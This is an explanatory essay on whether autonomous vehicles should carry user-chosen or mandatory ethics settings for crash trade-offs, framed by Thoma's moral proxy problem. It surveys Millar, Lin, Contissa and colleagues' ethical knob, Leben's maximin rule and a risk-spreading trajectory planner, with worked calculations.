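# Personalisable ethics settings for autonomous vehicles and the moral proxy problem

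## What are ethics settings and moral proxies?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself without continuous human input. Its movements shift risk from one person to another. For example, a lane change can make a pedestrian safer but put another driver in more danger, and in a few crashes every available path hurts somebody. An ethics setting is a rule or weighting, fixed before any accident, that governs how the vehicle trades one person's risk or harm against another's. Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed that each user should choose this setting, while others want a single setting for every vehicle. Their disagreement rests on the question of whom the vehicle acts for, which the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022).

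### From sensors to trade-offs

France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN (2023), distinguishes driver assistance, which supports a person who is still driving, from automated driving, which takes the driver's place for ordinary trips on the road or in town. In an automated vehicle, sensors gather data about the vehicle and its surroundings. Software interprets the data, plans a path, and controls speed and steering to follow it. The vehicle may also exchange messages with roadside equipment, other vehicles and remote human operators, which gives it information about traffic beyond the range of its own sensors.

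The software that plans a car's path has to work with probabilities, because no sensor can establish whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. It compares possible paths by scoring them with a rule that engineers call an objective function. In Thoma's example, the objective function rewards reaching the destination fast, using little fuel, avoiding accidents and keeping harm low when an accident is unavoidable, and it sets how much weight each goal gets. Designers may program the car's behaviour explicitly or train the system on data, but either way they usually want the car to take the action with the best expected score.

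Choosing the weights is an ethical decision. Speed and safety conflict on every trip, and a car whose designers gave safety unlimited weight would never drive. Somebody therefore has to decide how much delay a given cut in risk is worth, and how to weigh danger to the people inside the car against danger to the people outside it. Human drivers make these decisions on the spot, often by reflex, and most could not state the rule they follow. Society accepts this. In an essay on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, the philosopher Patrick Lin observes that we license new drivers after a 40-minute test because we presume they will use good judgment in situations the test never covered. Thoma points out that someone has to write down a machine's response in some form, and that they have time to think about it, unlike a driver in the middle of a crash.

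### The tunnel and the cyclist

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Jason Millar. Steve is riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, fast approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs out just before the entrance, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane. The car cannot stop in time. It can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel entrance and kill Steve.

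Millar put a version of this case to general readers in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), published on the robotics news site Robohub. Most people ask what the car should do, but Millar thought it was just as important to ask who should decide, a question that got far less attention. By analogy with medical consent, he argued that the person in the car should often decide in cases like this one. Handing Steve the controls at the last moment would not solve the problem, because he may have no time to react, as a writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out. To have a say, Steve would need to make his choice before the trip.

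The tunnel is a dilemma situation, meaning that harm to someone is unavoidable and the vehicle's path determines who suffers it. Thoma points out that such situations are rare, and that thought experiments about them are unrealistic because the reader knows for certain who will die on each path. Thoma also suggests that balancing risks correctly in ordinary driving may matter more.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van approaches from the other direction. The wider the car swings, the safer the cyclist is, but the closer the car's passengers come to the van. The car can also wait until the van has passed, but this causes a delay. Probably nobody gets hurt in any of these cases. Yet the software needs some figure for the gap, and that figure divides a small risk between the people in the car and the cyclist. Noah Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and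 the Duty to Act*, describes the general problem that an automated vehicle may have to expose its own passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or greater one. An ethics setting covers this sort of choice as well as the tunnel case, and a car would face this sort far more often.

Expected harm is the standard way of putting such risks on one scale. It is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome is, summed over all the outcomes. In Thoma's example, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside, while a second car, carrying two people, comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a collision that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving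 car's own passenger is safe either way.

- Staying in lane: 0.003 × 1 death = 0.003 expected deaths
- Changing lanes: 0.001 × 2 deaths = 0.002 expected deaths

By this measure the car should change lanes, which would save about one life over a thousand such encounters. The sum counts every life equally, but an ethics setting could change that, for instance by giving the passenger's life extra weight when the passenger is also at risk. Thoma's argument about risk depends on a further question, whether the car should always choose the option with the lower figure.

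The same arithmetic shows why the gap a car leaves when overtaking a cyclist matters. If a slightly narrower gap adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing the cyclist, no owner would notice the difference, but over ten million overtakings it would cause about ten more deaths.

### Personal and mandatory settings

A personal ethics setting, also called personalisable or customisable, is one that the individual user chooses. A mandatory ethics setting is a single setting that the authorities require in all vehicles and that users cannot change. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) frame the choice between them as a question of who should select the criteria a car follows when it cannot avoid harming someone. They imagine a knob that would let a passenger favour other people, favour the people in the car, or treat everyone alike.

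A personal ethics setting need not be selfish, though many discussions assume that most users would protect themselves. Tomislav Bracanović makes the same assumption in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* but says that it is not part of the definition. In an example from Robohub, a very old passenger might always prefer the car to hit a wall rather than a child. A mandatory ethics setting can also have different contents. Its defenders usually have in mind a rule that minimises total harm, but a government could instead require every car to put its own passengers first.

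Another option is for each manufacturer to fix a setting for its own cars, with no common rule and no control for the user. Contissa and colleagues expect that market pressure would then favour cars that protect their passengers, since passengers decide which car to buy or rent. Bracanović wants no ethics settings at all, meaning that cars should contain no rule for choosing one human life over another. That would remove the tunnel case as a matter for deliberate programming, but cars would still need a figure for the cyclist.

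### Acting on someone's behalf

A moral proxy is a person or machine that makes a morally significant decision on someone else's behalf, as a relative does when making medical decisions for an unconscious patient. In *Proxy Prudence*, a paper for a 2014 robotics law conference, Millar drew on bioethics to argue that a robot can sometimes be a moral proxy. This conflicts with the common view that tools have no moral character and only the people who design and use them do, which Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, calls technological neutrality. That view seems right for a hammer but is less helpful in the tunnel case, where Steve is not steering and no engineer is present. Which of two people dies depends on a decision someone made months earlier, perhaps without realising they were making it.

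Thoma argues that a car can decide for a human even though the car itself bears no responsibility. Such machines make decisions, in the sense that they process information and select actions without continuous human input. But they fall short of the agency that would make it sensible to blame them, and human judgment remains the standard for whether their decisions are good or bad. As long as that holds, she thinks, we can treat such a machine as an extension of the agency of the people it serves. It need not understand what it is doing to act on their behalf, just as a standing order at a bank needs no understanding to pay a tenant's rent.

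That leaves open which people the car is an extension of. Thoma sorts the candidates by how much they control. A low-level agent is the person who would have faced the single decision without the machine, such as the driver or user of one car. In the tunnel case, this is Steve. A high-level agent is someone who can control the choices of many machines at once, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. The labels refer to the scope of the decision, not rank. The moral proxy problem is to determine for whom an artificial agent *should* act as a moral proxy. Finding out who configured the software doesn't solve it, because even if the manufacturer wrote the rule that kills Steve, it may have had a duty to write the rule Steve would have wanted.

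Before self-driving cars, there was little reason to ask who should make driving decisions, because millions of drivers each made their own and nobody could make them all together. Lawmakers could set traffic rules, but people tend to excuse a driver who breaks one with half a second to react, and drivers would not have accepted the state controlling every manoeuvre. Software lets a few designers make these decisions for all the cars that run it, and gives regulators much of the same control through those designers.

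Thoma distinguishes two purposes that an answer to the moral proxy problem would serve. The first is to assign responsibility, both after the fact (who should compensate the child's family?) and in advance (who must oversee the car and keep it under control?). The second is to frame the design choice. If the car is Steve's proxy, its designers should consider one passenger and one child on one road, and ask what Steve could reasonably choose there. If it is a proxy for the manufacturer or for society, they should judge a rule by its total results over all the emergencies that cars running the same software will meet. Thoma argues that these two framings sometimes yield different rules once risk is involved.

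Responsibility and framing usually go together, because we tend to look at a decision from the point of view of whoever is responsible for it. A personal ethics setting gives the user real control over what the car does, so the user would be mainly responsible, and the decision would mainly be framed from their point of view. But Thoma imagines a case where the two separate. Designers do their best to estimate what users would want on reflection and build that into the car, without giving users any control. The framing is then low-level, since the designers are trying to choose as Steve would, but most of the responsibility arguably stays with the designers because Steve never chose anything.

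### A short history of the debate

The vocabulary is older than the best-known papers. In a 2013 talk, *What do Cars Think of Trolley Problems*, Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin already held that foreseeable cars would be moral proxies and not moral agents, and proposed that users choose among vehicles with different ethical profiles, within limits. In 2014 Millar published the tunnel case, and he and Lin debated in *Wired* whether cars should have adjustable ethics. In a 2015 article, Millar argued for leaving such choices to users. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defended a mandatory setting, arguing that personal ones would lead to results society does not want. The same year, Contissa and colleagues worked out how a personal setting might operate and how the law would treat the passenger who chose it. In a 2022 chapter, Thoma observed that people who object to mandatory settings as paternalistic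 have already assumed that the decision belongs to the user, and she asked what would justify that assumption.

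## Why might the choice belong to the user?

Millar argues by analogy with medicine that users should choose. A device that settles a moral question acts on behalf of whoever chose its settings. In medical ethics, anyone who acts on a patient's behalf must represent the patient's wishes. Steve, the passenger in the tunnel case, is in the patient's position because his life is at risk. Millar concludes that the car should act on Steve's wishes and that its designers should give him a way to state them.

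### Jane's defibrillator

The medical half of the argument concerns Jane, a fictional patient whose story Millar adapted from first-person accounts. Jane is at high risk of sudden, life-threatening heart rhythms, so she agrees to have an internal cardiac defibrillator, a small implant that monitors her heartbeat and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. After three years without incident, she feels lightheaded in a meeting at work and gets a jolt in the chest that she compares to a horse's kick, followed by several more. Paramedics find her conscious but in shock. At the hospital, her doctors tell her the device performed perfectly and saved her life.

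Without the implant, Jane's colleagues would have called an ambulance, and the paramedics would have decided whether to try to resuscitate her. The implant takes over both the decision and the treatment. It will try to save her whenever it is on, so a patient who has refused resuscitation wants it off. Whether it is on or off therefore settles a moral question about Jane's death, but she cannot switch it herself. If it stays on after she has decided against resuscitation, it carries out somebody else's decision.

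Medicine already has rules for people who decide on a patient's behalf. Courts in Canada and the United States expect a proxy to choose what the patient would choose if able to judge soundly. An ideal proxy would make no decisions and would only pass on the patient's wishes. Relatives find this hard because their own views influence their decisions. In one Canadian case, the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old refused routine surgery on a shunt that drained fluid from his brain, believing it would only prolong a life of suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia did not accept that refusing was in the boy's best interests. Millar suggests that a well-designed device might come closer to the ideal than a relative does, since human proxies are prone to bias and emotion.

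A patient who can decide needs no proxy. Until the later twentieth century, doctors commonly decided for such patients anyway, and often lied to them, a practice now called paternalism. The modern standard is informed consent, which requires that patients understand the decision, make it freely, have a reasonably full set of options and be able to change their minds later. Millar applies this standard to device settings. A default that nobody explained to Jane fails it, because she has unknowingly handed over a moral decision.

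### From the patient to the passenger

If engineers at Google program Steve's car to protect him whenever the car is not legally at fault, then on Millar's account the car is Google's proxy. Steve may believe that he ought to risk his own life to save a child's, but in the tunnel the car would still kill the child to protect him. Millar thinks Steve is the right person to decide because his life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not.

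Millar also holds that leaving Steve out is paternalistic even if the car's programming happens to match his wishes. The medical analogy supports this, since a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs even a patient who would have said yes. The standard is demanding, because even Thoma's well-meaning designers fail it when they build in their best estimate of what users would want.

Designers should therefore tell users which settings have moral consequences and have them choose explicitly. Millar worries mostly about engineers who make moral decisions for users by accident, thinking they are only choosing a default. On Robohub, he notes that health workers seek explicit consent for serious interventions and assume it for minor ones, and he recommends a similar test for cars. He thinks asking drivers about every possible crash would put unreasonable barriers in the way of design and delay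 the safety benefits. Under this test, the tunnel case plainly calls for explicit consent. It's less clear whether the gap a car leaves beside a cyclist does, since the risk is tiny on each pass but adds up.

### The other life in the tunnel

The medical analogy starts to fail because Jane's switch determines only whether Jane lives, while Steve's setting also determines whether the child lives. A medical proxy speaks for a patient about that patient's own treatment and has no authority to decide whether the patient or a stranger in the next bed survives. One commenter on Practical Ethics offered a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

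Informed consent does not help Steve either, because the child has not consented to anything. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2023) likewise objects that buyers of self-driving cars sign consent forms, but nobody asks the bystanders the cars might hit.

Millar would rather have Steve decide than Google because Steve's life is directly at risk, but so is the child's. If that gives Steve authority over the outcome, it gives the child the same authority, and they cannot both have their way. The commenter on Practical Ethics imagines a child who carries a transponder that exchanges messages with approaching cars. The car would then have two sets of instructions, one from Steve and one from the child's parents, who would almost certainly put their child first. The commenter thinks the transponder changes nothing morally, because there were always two people to consider.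 The decision would have to be collective, which implies government regulation.

Thoma objects more generally that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if that choice was rightfully theirs. A council that stops a man from building on his neighbour's garden is not being paternalistic, because the garden was never his to build on. So before we can call a mandatory ethics setting paternalistic, we need to show that the decision belongs to Steve, which is the question at issue in the moral proxy problem. The word also fits badly because paternalism usually means interfering with people for their own good, and a rule that makes cars swerve into the wall is for the child's good.

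### What Millar can answer

Millar can fall back on a more modest position. In a reply to the discussion on Practical Ethics, he explained that he devised the tunnel case to show some limits to engineers' moral authority, and denied that he simply wanted owners to override safety settings for their own benefit. On this reading, his argument only has to show that Steve has a better claim to make the decision than the manufacturer does. That comparison seems right to me, because Steve would have made the decision if he had been driving, and he will bear the consequences.

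 It is much weaker against a legislature, which answers to pedestrians and parents as well as to car owners.

He could also point out that Steve's two options differ morally. If Steve chooses the wall, he gives up his own protection and harms nobody else. In the Practical Ethics post, the philosopher Roger Crisp observed that few people would say a driver was wrong to die in the child's place, whereas some would say that driving on kills the child unjustly. Crisp concluded that swerving is morally safer and that, other things equal, cars should kill their users before they kill innocent people in the road. A commenter objected that people admire the driver's sacrifice because it goes beyond duty, and that few would accept forcing it on anyone.

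If the commenter is right, only Steve can properly choose to sacrifice himself, which is a reason to give him a setting. But this reason covers only settings that let Steve take on more risk himself. A setting that moves risk from Steve to the child needs a different defence. Even the choice to sacrifice himself is Steve's alone only when he has no passengers. On Robohub, Millar allows that a committed animal lover might choose to hit the wall to save a deer. If the same man had his daughter in the passenger seat, he would be making that choice for her too.

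Millar's remaining argument is that the tunnel case has no correct answer, so any answer a designer imposes is arbitrary. Yet he also thinks it would be absurd to let someone buy a car that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why, if there is no right answer, users' convictions should count only within a certain range. Crisp suggests instead that a right answer exists somewhere within that range, but nobody knows where, so individuals should choose for themselves. This leads to the same policy as Millar's view. But ignorance alone doesn't favour the user, because a parliament could equally well pick an answer from within the range. The case for the user also needs a principle about who should decide when people disagree.

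### Leaving disputed questions to individuals

Liberal neutrality holds that policy-makers, and perhaps large companies, should not impose one view on a matter about which reasonable people disagree. Thoma, following the political philosopher John Rawls, describes such disagreement as the political problem of how a society can treat everyone fairly when its members will go on disagreeing. One solution is to divide up decisions so that each person has authority over some of them, which the philosopher Gerald Gaus calls a "partition of the moral space". Freedom of religion is an example. With personal ethics settings, Steve's and his neighbour's cars would each follow their owner's ethics, and no official would have to say which owner was right.

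This argument avoids Thoma's objection about paternalism because it gives a reason for assigning the decision to Steve now, rather than assuming it was his all along. It also applies to cases that Millar's argument doesn't cover. In Thoma's dual-carriageway example, the car's passenger is safe either way, so Millar's reason for consulting the passenger does not apply. But reasonable people may still disagree about what the car should do, so neutrality could still count against an official answer.

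It is harder to see why the passenger should get the decision instead. Freedom of religion keeps people's choices separate because one family's worship leaves the family next door free to worship differently. But Steve's setting affects the child. To the child's parents, a government that lets Steve choose is not neutral, because it has given one side the decision.

The law already lets people make choices that endanger others, such as buying a heavier car than they need or driving at night when they could wait until morning. So a partition can include some power to put strangers at risk. These liberties are tolerable partly because the law limits them and partly because most adults have them as well as being put at risk by them. A setting that favours passengers meets the second condition poorly, because children, and adults who always walk or cycle, bear the extra risk and never get to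 choose a setting.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, make a related argument about fairness. Crash settings affect how risk is distributed among everyone who uses public space. If many users choose separately, their combined preferences could lead cars to systematically put older people, cyclists or members of ethnic minorities in greater danger, even though those people had no influence over the settings. This suggests that a body representing everybody, typically a parliament or government, should have the final authority.

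Neutrality can also support a common rule. Thoma notes that a principle every reasonable view can endorse is also neutral, and that adopting one makes more sense where separate choices would leave everyone worse off, as Gogoll and Müller believe they would. She still finds neutrality a promising reason to favour the user where the results of one car's settings don't depend on other people's settings. The argument seems most convincing for choices such as accepting a longer journey to cut emissions, where the user bears most of the burden. It is least convincing in the tunnel case, because the user may save his own life by the choice while the person harmed has no say.

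### User choice as part of a resilient road system

In *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) begin their defence of user choice with the road network as a whole. They count anything undesirable, from a delay to a fatal crash, as a failure of the network. Autonomous vehicles should prevent many failures, since software does not get drunk or tired, but some will still happen. A car's only options may be to go off a bridge, run over cyclists or hit pedestrians who have stepped out without looking. The authors call a network resilient if it keeps its most important features when failures happen.

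Somebody has to decide which features to protect. Soltanzadeh and colleagues draw a comparison with the Australian bushfires of the time. To make a region more resilient to fire, people must decide what matters most to them, such as human life, wildlife or power plants, and then set up ways of protecting it. On the roads, people may care about fairness, low casualties, the environment or holding wrongdoers to account. An ethics setting such as "protect the passengers" gives one of these priority. Without such settings, the paper argues, machine learning algorithms would make the choice in ways that people cannot always predict and that may look random.

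The argument so far supports having some ethics setting, and Soltanzadeh and colleagues accept that a mandatory one would also work. Their case for user choice rests on counting personal autonomy among society's core values. If the user picked the setting, that value is preserved in a crash, whichever setting it was. Ideally, users could change the setting for each trip. Soltanzadeh and colleagues also argue that such settings narrow the responsibility gap, meaning cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

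The argument depends almost entirely on whether a passenger's autonomy extends to decisions about what happens to other people, and little on the idea of resilience. Soltanzadeh and colleagues define autonomy as authority over decisions of practical importance to one's own life, but a decision about whether to hit the child is of great practical importance to the child's life. User choice might also damage other things they want the network to preserve. They say society copes better with road accidents when the handling of them does not make people doubt that society is just. The public might well have such doubts if it learned that a passenger had chosen in advance to let pedestrians die.

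### Autonomy in the European experts' report

Personal autonomy also has some official standing in Europe. In 2020, fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, whose eight principles include autonomy, justice, responsibility and inclusive deliberation. Fossa (2022) explains in *Autonomy and Automation* that the experts want vehicles to protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to live by their own idea of a good life.

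Fossa finds that this principle demands both control over driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or which roads to avoid, and the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. These demands call for different vehicles. Control over driving decisions favours a car that shares the driving with a person. But someone whose disability prevents them from driving usually can't share the driving either, and would gain independence only from a car that does all of it. A commuter who wants to read on the way to work would also need such a car.

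A personal ethics setting seems to meet both demands, because the car does all the driving while the user's values guide it. Fossa agrees that there may be a problem if people other than the passengers set a car's crash values, but doubts that choosing preferences in advance gives users enough control to satisfy the principle. Soltanzadeh and colleagues are more optimistic, because users who choose beforehand have time to reflect. They seem right about the tunnel. Fossa's doubt is stronger in ordinary traffic, where a driver can see a particular cyclist wobbling and leave more room. Choosing a general preference before the trip doesn't give the user that kind of control.

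In their chapter, Santoni de Sio and Fossa find a third kind of autonomy in the experts' report, which is people's ability to influence public decisions about transport. This weakens the link between autonomy and user choice. Pedestrians can't adjust the car's setting but may be able to vote, so a rule adopted by a parliament could respect their autonomy better than one adopted by Steve. Someone who accepts the experts' principle can therefore support either a personal or a mandatory ethics setting.

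### Menus and victims

Patrick Lin (2014) opposes user choice on the grounds that a menu of ethics settings invites people to choose victims. In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, he imagines customers who put their own lives first, customers who count all lives equally, and one who wants to minimise her own legal liability and costs. Unlike a driver who swerves in a panic, a person who picks a setting at home has decided calmly, in advance, whose safety the car will sacrifice. The user may also end up solely responsible for the result.

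A case in Lin's *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2015) suggests that people could choose victims without realising it. Your car is waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which might give you whiplash. As programmed, the car turns right to get out of the way. The truck carries on through the intersection and kills some of the children. Lin thinks we might forgive a driver who did this in a panic, but would judge a programmer who wrote the rule a year earlier more harshly. The programmer's choice looks like premeditated homicide if they foresaw the deaths, and gross negligence if they didn't.

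Lin is writing about programmers, but a user who chose to put passengers first would be in a similar position. This is a difficulty for Millar, whose standard is informed consent. A patient who refuses resuscitation can understand fairly well what will happen, whereas a user who ticks "protect the passengers" is probably picturing the tunnel and is unlikely to think of the truck and the children. Designers could describe some such cases, but not all of them.

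The usual reply to Lin is that regulators can limit which settings are available. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would ban any setting that lets users discriminate between other road users by race or gender. They compare this ban to seat-belt laws, which also restrict freedom a little to prevent severe harm. Millar's remark about the car that swerves only to avoid males shows that he too wants limits. Santoni de Sio and Fossa add that such discriminatory settings would already be illegal in many jurisdictions.

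A limited menu excludes the ugliest options, but options that look harmless can still discriminate. Lin's customer, for example, wants to minimise her legal costs. Where courts base compensation for a death partly on lost earnings, killing a poor person costs less than killing a rich one, so software that minimised her costs would tend to steer towards the poor. Regulators could ban that option too, but a setting that puts passengers first would still select victims by whether they are inside or outside the car.

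Regulators make a moral judgment for everyone each time they remove an option, which leaves the user less to decide. If they leave only one option, the ethics setting is mandatory. Lin would rather start with common standards, which industry should develop and regulators should supply if industry fails. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would start with a wide menu and cut only what is wrongfully discriminatory, so they would let users give extra weight to passengers. But they justify their cuts on the grounds that the duty to protect others from harm outweighs the duty to respect a user's autonomy. That reason would equally justify cutting a setting that sacrifices children's lives to spare a passenger whiplash.

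## How would a vehicle carry out a user's ethical choice?

"Protect the passengers" is too vague for a car to act on. The software picks a path by comparing scores, so a user's preference can affect the choice only if it changes those scores or limits which paths the car considers. The best-known way of doing this is the ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues, which has a simple version with three positions and a continuous version that accounts for probabilities.

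### The three modes

In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, everyone counts equally and the car takes the path with the fewest deaths. Contissa and colleagues apply these modes to three accidents from survey research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. They assume at first that the car can predict exactly who will die on each path.

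| Accident | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight kills several pedestrians; swerving kills one passer-by | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| Going straight kills one pedestrian; swerving kills the passenger | Swerves | Tie | Goes straight |
| Going straight kills several pedestrians; swerving kills the passenger | Swerves | Swerves | Goes straight |

The tunnel case, with one passenger and one child, matches the middle row. Impartial mode doesn't settle the choice there, so the car must use a default or choose at random. If it uses a default, someone other than Steve probably set it, and that person decides who dies even though Steve picked the mode.

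In the top row the setting makes no difference, because the passenger is safe either way. A human driver might go straight and argue that letting several people die is less bad than killing one. Contissa and colleagues think this defence fails for a car, because whoever decides its behaviour in advance chooses going straight as deliberately as swerving, so they have the car minimise deaths. A user who thinks killing is worse than letting die cannot express that view with the knob, which only adjusts the balance between the passenger and everyone else.

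Steve could turn the knob before each trip, for instance when he has a child on board. Contissa and colleagues also suggest that egoistic mode could protect the passenger's family as well as the passenger.

### Weights and probabilities

Outcomes are rarely certain, so the continuous version uses weights. The knob's position, x, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of a third party's life. At x = 0.5 the two lives count equally. At x = 0.6 the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the third party's. For each path, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by the probability that the path kills them, and it takes the path with the lower result.

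In the published example, x is 0.6. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian.

- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7 instead of 0.9, going straight would score 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because 0.5 is less than 0.7.

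Let p be the passenger's risk from swerving and q the pedestrian's risk from going straight. If the user's setting gives weight x to the passenger's risk and 1 − x to the pedestrian's, the car swerves when x × p is less than (1 − x) × q, or equivalently when q/p is greater than x/(1 − x). At x = 0.6, that threshold is 1.5. If p is 0.5, the car therefore swerves only if q is above 0.75, whereas an impartial car swerves once q is above 0.5. When q is between 0.5 and 0.75, the user's setting makes the car go straight even though that path is more dangerous overall.

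Suppose the dial is set near its far end, at x = 0.95, swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and going straight scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the car goes straight and kills the pedestrian. In lecture slides, Contissa and colleagues compare this with the same accident at x = 0.6, where the scores are 0.06 and 0.40 and the car swerves. The choice flips at about x = 0.91.

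A user could easily misjudge such a dial. Turning it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ratio of the passenger's weight to a stranger's from 1 to 1.5, but turning it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 9 to 99. At a ratio of 99, the car would run over a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Marking the dial with the ratio would mislead users less than marking it with x. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the most selfish settings, and they leave it to each legal system to set a limit. If the limit were 0.6, the car could never expose a pedestrian to more than 1.5 times the risk it spared the passenger.

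When several people are at risk, the car multiplies each option's score by the number of people that option endangers. With four passengers, two pedestrians and the original risks of 0.5 and 0.9, swerving scores 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and going straight scores 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car goes straight. An impartial car would do the same, since swerving would cause 2 expected deaths and going straight would cause 1.8.

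### Total harm or the worst-off person

The sums above add up everyone's risk. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed another way of combining risks, based on Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing which position they would occupy. According to *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020), the car estimates each person's chance of survival on each path, then takes the path where the lowest chance is highest. If paths tie, it compares the next-worst-off people, and if they still tie, it picks at random.

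Contissa and colleagues give a case where Leben's rule and the total-harm rule lead to different choices. Going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian. Swerving has a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. The total-harm rule favours going straight, with 0.9 expected deaths against 1.8 for swerving. Leben's rule favours swerving because it lowers the highest risk any one person faces from 0.9 to 0.6, even though it doubles the expected deaths.

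Contissa and colleagues object that people who did not know their position would reject this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four has a 0.9/4 = 0.225 chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 1.8/4 = 0.45 chance if it swerves. (The paper misprints the second figure as 0.5.) A defender of Leben could reply that Rawls wanted people to guard against the worst position rather than minimise their overall chance of dying. But the worst outcome on either path is death, which is just as bad for someone who had a 0.6 risk of it as for someone who had a 0.9 risk.

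Leben's rule is more plausible when the injuries differ in severity. Suppose that if the car goes straight, one pedestrian will certainly lose the use of both legs, and if it swerves, three passers-by will certainly lose the use of one leg each. If the first injury counts as 0.6 of a death and the second as 0.3, the total-harm rule selects going straight (0.6 against 0.9), but Leben's rule selects swerving. Contissa and colleagues think fairness might support swerving, though they call this very debatable. A user with a view on such cases would need to choose a rule for combining harms as well as a weight for the passenger.

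### Menus of theories and settings that cars learn

Millan-Blanquel and colleagues at the University of Sheffield designed a system that lets the user choose an entire ethical theory on the car's screen. The six options are utilitarianism, distributive justice, two versions of duty-based ethics, altruism and ethical egoism. Each theory ranks the same eight concerns differently. Under utilitarianism, the first priority is to harm as few people as possible and the second is to keep injuries as light as possible. Distributive justice reverses these two. Altruism puts people outside the car first and passengers second, while egoism does the opposite. One of the duty-based options gives children inside the car the same top priority as people outside it, because a child has not knowingly accepted the risk of the ride.

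The car uses this ranking only when it cannot find a safe manoeuvre, and it must also obey legal limits stored in its memory. One limit is that egoism applies only when the number of people outside the car equals the number inside. An egoistic Sheffield car could therefore save Steve in the tunnel, but unlike a car with the knob set to egoism, it could not sacrifice several pedestrians to save him.

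Buyers would probably understand a ranked list more easily than a weight of 0.6, but a ranking doesn't specify how much more one priority matters than another. If "do not harm passengers" comes first, the Sheffield rankings, unlike the knob's formula, don't determine whether a 1% risk of bruising a passenger outweighs a 50% risk of killing a cyclist. The rankings also leave the tunnel case unresolved for a utilitarian, since one person suffers on either path and utilitarianism is indifferent to whether that person is inside or outside the car.

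Lecture slides by Contissa and colleagues describe a simulation of how settings might change with experience. In it, 1,000 cars start with random knob positions and adjust them over 1,000 rounds. In preliminary results, the cars soon became egoistic when selfish choices cost little, but became altruistic when the cost was high, for example because of fines or insurance premiums. If real users responded in the same way, a regulator could influence their settings through prices without removing any option.

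In *A Genetic Approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) had the car work out the knob's position itself. They simulated a population of neural networks and improved it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the networks that score best, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this over many generations. The networks were meant to learn from collisions how to balance passengers' ethical preferences against social values. According to student lecture notes, cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a car earned a reward for swerving where the average car would have gone straight, and a penalty for going straight where the average car would have swerved.

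In this design, the user's preference is only one of several inputs, and the person who writes the reward function decides how much it counts. Much of the control therefore passes from Steve back to the designers. Calling the result a knob is a little misleading, because Steve no longer has the final say over the setting.

### A planner that spreads risk

The knob's formula covers accidents in which each path endangers one kind of person and the only harm is death, but ordinary traffic is more complicated. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that scores every path by the risk it creates for every road user, whether or not a crash is likely.

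The planner generates many possible paths and estimates each person's risk, meaning expected harm, on each one. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate collision probabilities. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the harm formula to American crash records, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

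The planner then sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. Among the remaining paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined score for risk, travel time and discomfort. If every path exceeds the limit, it chooses by risk alone. The car repeats this process at every time step.

The cost for risk has four parts, and weights determine how much each one matters:

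- the average risk across all road users
- the inequality of risk, measured by the differences between pairs of people
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is
- a discount on the risk to people who helped create the danger, such as a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule

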